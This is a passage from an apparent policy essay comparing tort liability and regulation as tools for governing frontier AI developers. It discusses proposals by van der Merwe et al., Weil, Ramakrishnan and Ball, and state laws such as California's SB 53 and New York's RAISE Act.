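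The recent dispute is about whether to rely mainly on liability or on regulation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) would choose regulation if they could have only one, but they would use liability to fill the gaps until regulators were ready and to support them afterwards. Their reasons include developers' limited assets and the winner's curse, since safety rules would bind even a company that underestimated the danger. Lawsuits also take years and usually end in settlements, so judges may be slow to work out what the law requires of AI developers.

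They nevertheless see advantages in liability. Courts can judge each case on its facts, while written rules may fall behind the technology. The industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Liability also gives a company a reason to do more than the rules require, because obeying them doesn't automatically protect it from being sued.

Weil wants to rely mainly on liability, because a regulator can't require a precaution that nobody has discovered, but a developer that expects to pay for the risk has a reason to look for one. He proposes near-miss damages and compulsory insurance to address the problems of limited assets and overconfidence. He accepts rules that clearly pass a cost-benefit test, as long as they don't replace the right to sue.

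Weil also accepts that liability can't do everything. Companies might move to countries with weaker laws, and courts there might not enforce an American judgment, so he suggests treaties. A laboratory may be unable to protect its models from a foreign government's hackers, however much it would owe if they succeeded, so he suggests security rules along with direct government help. He would also use public money to support safety research.

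His case is strongest for harms that companies can pay for, where a developer can use knowledge that a regulator doesn't have. It is weaker for the largest harms, because near-miss damages depend on a warning incident coming before the catastrophe, on legislatures changing the law, and on the Supreme Court allowing the awards. Safety rules need none of these, but somebody has to know which rules would help. If nobody does, a regulator can still require testing, independent inspection or a delay.

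Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation since the 2024 article. He now calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating dangers that only they can discover. He wants the law to require those investigations.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes weakening liability in exchange for oversight. Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This could attract companies that would resist compulsory rules. But van der Merwe et al. had already warned that such protection gives companies less reason to exceed the required standard, which could stop safety practices from improving while they are still primitive.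 It would also remove much of developers' already weak incentive to prevent misuse.

No legislature has enacted any of these schemes for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are closer to what van der Merwe and his co-authors wanted, since they regulate developers' safety plans but don't charge for the remaining risk. A single state could authorise near-miss damages in its own courts, and Weil thinks even that would achieve a lot. Trout's fee and Friedman's shared liability would probably require an act of Congress, because a developer could avoid one state's fee by training its models in another.
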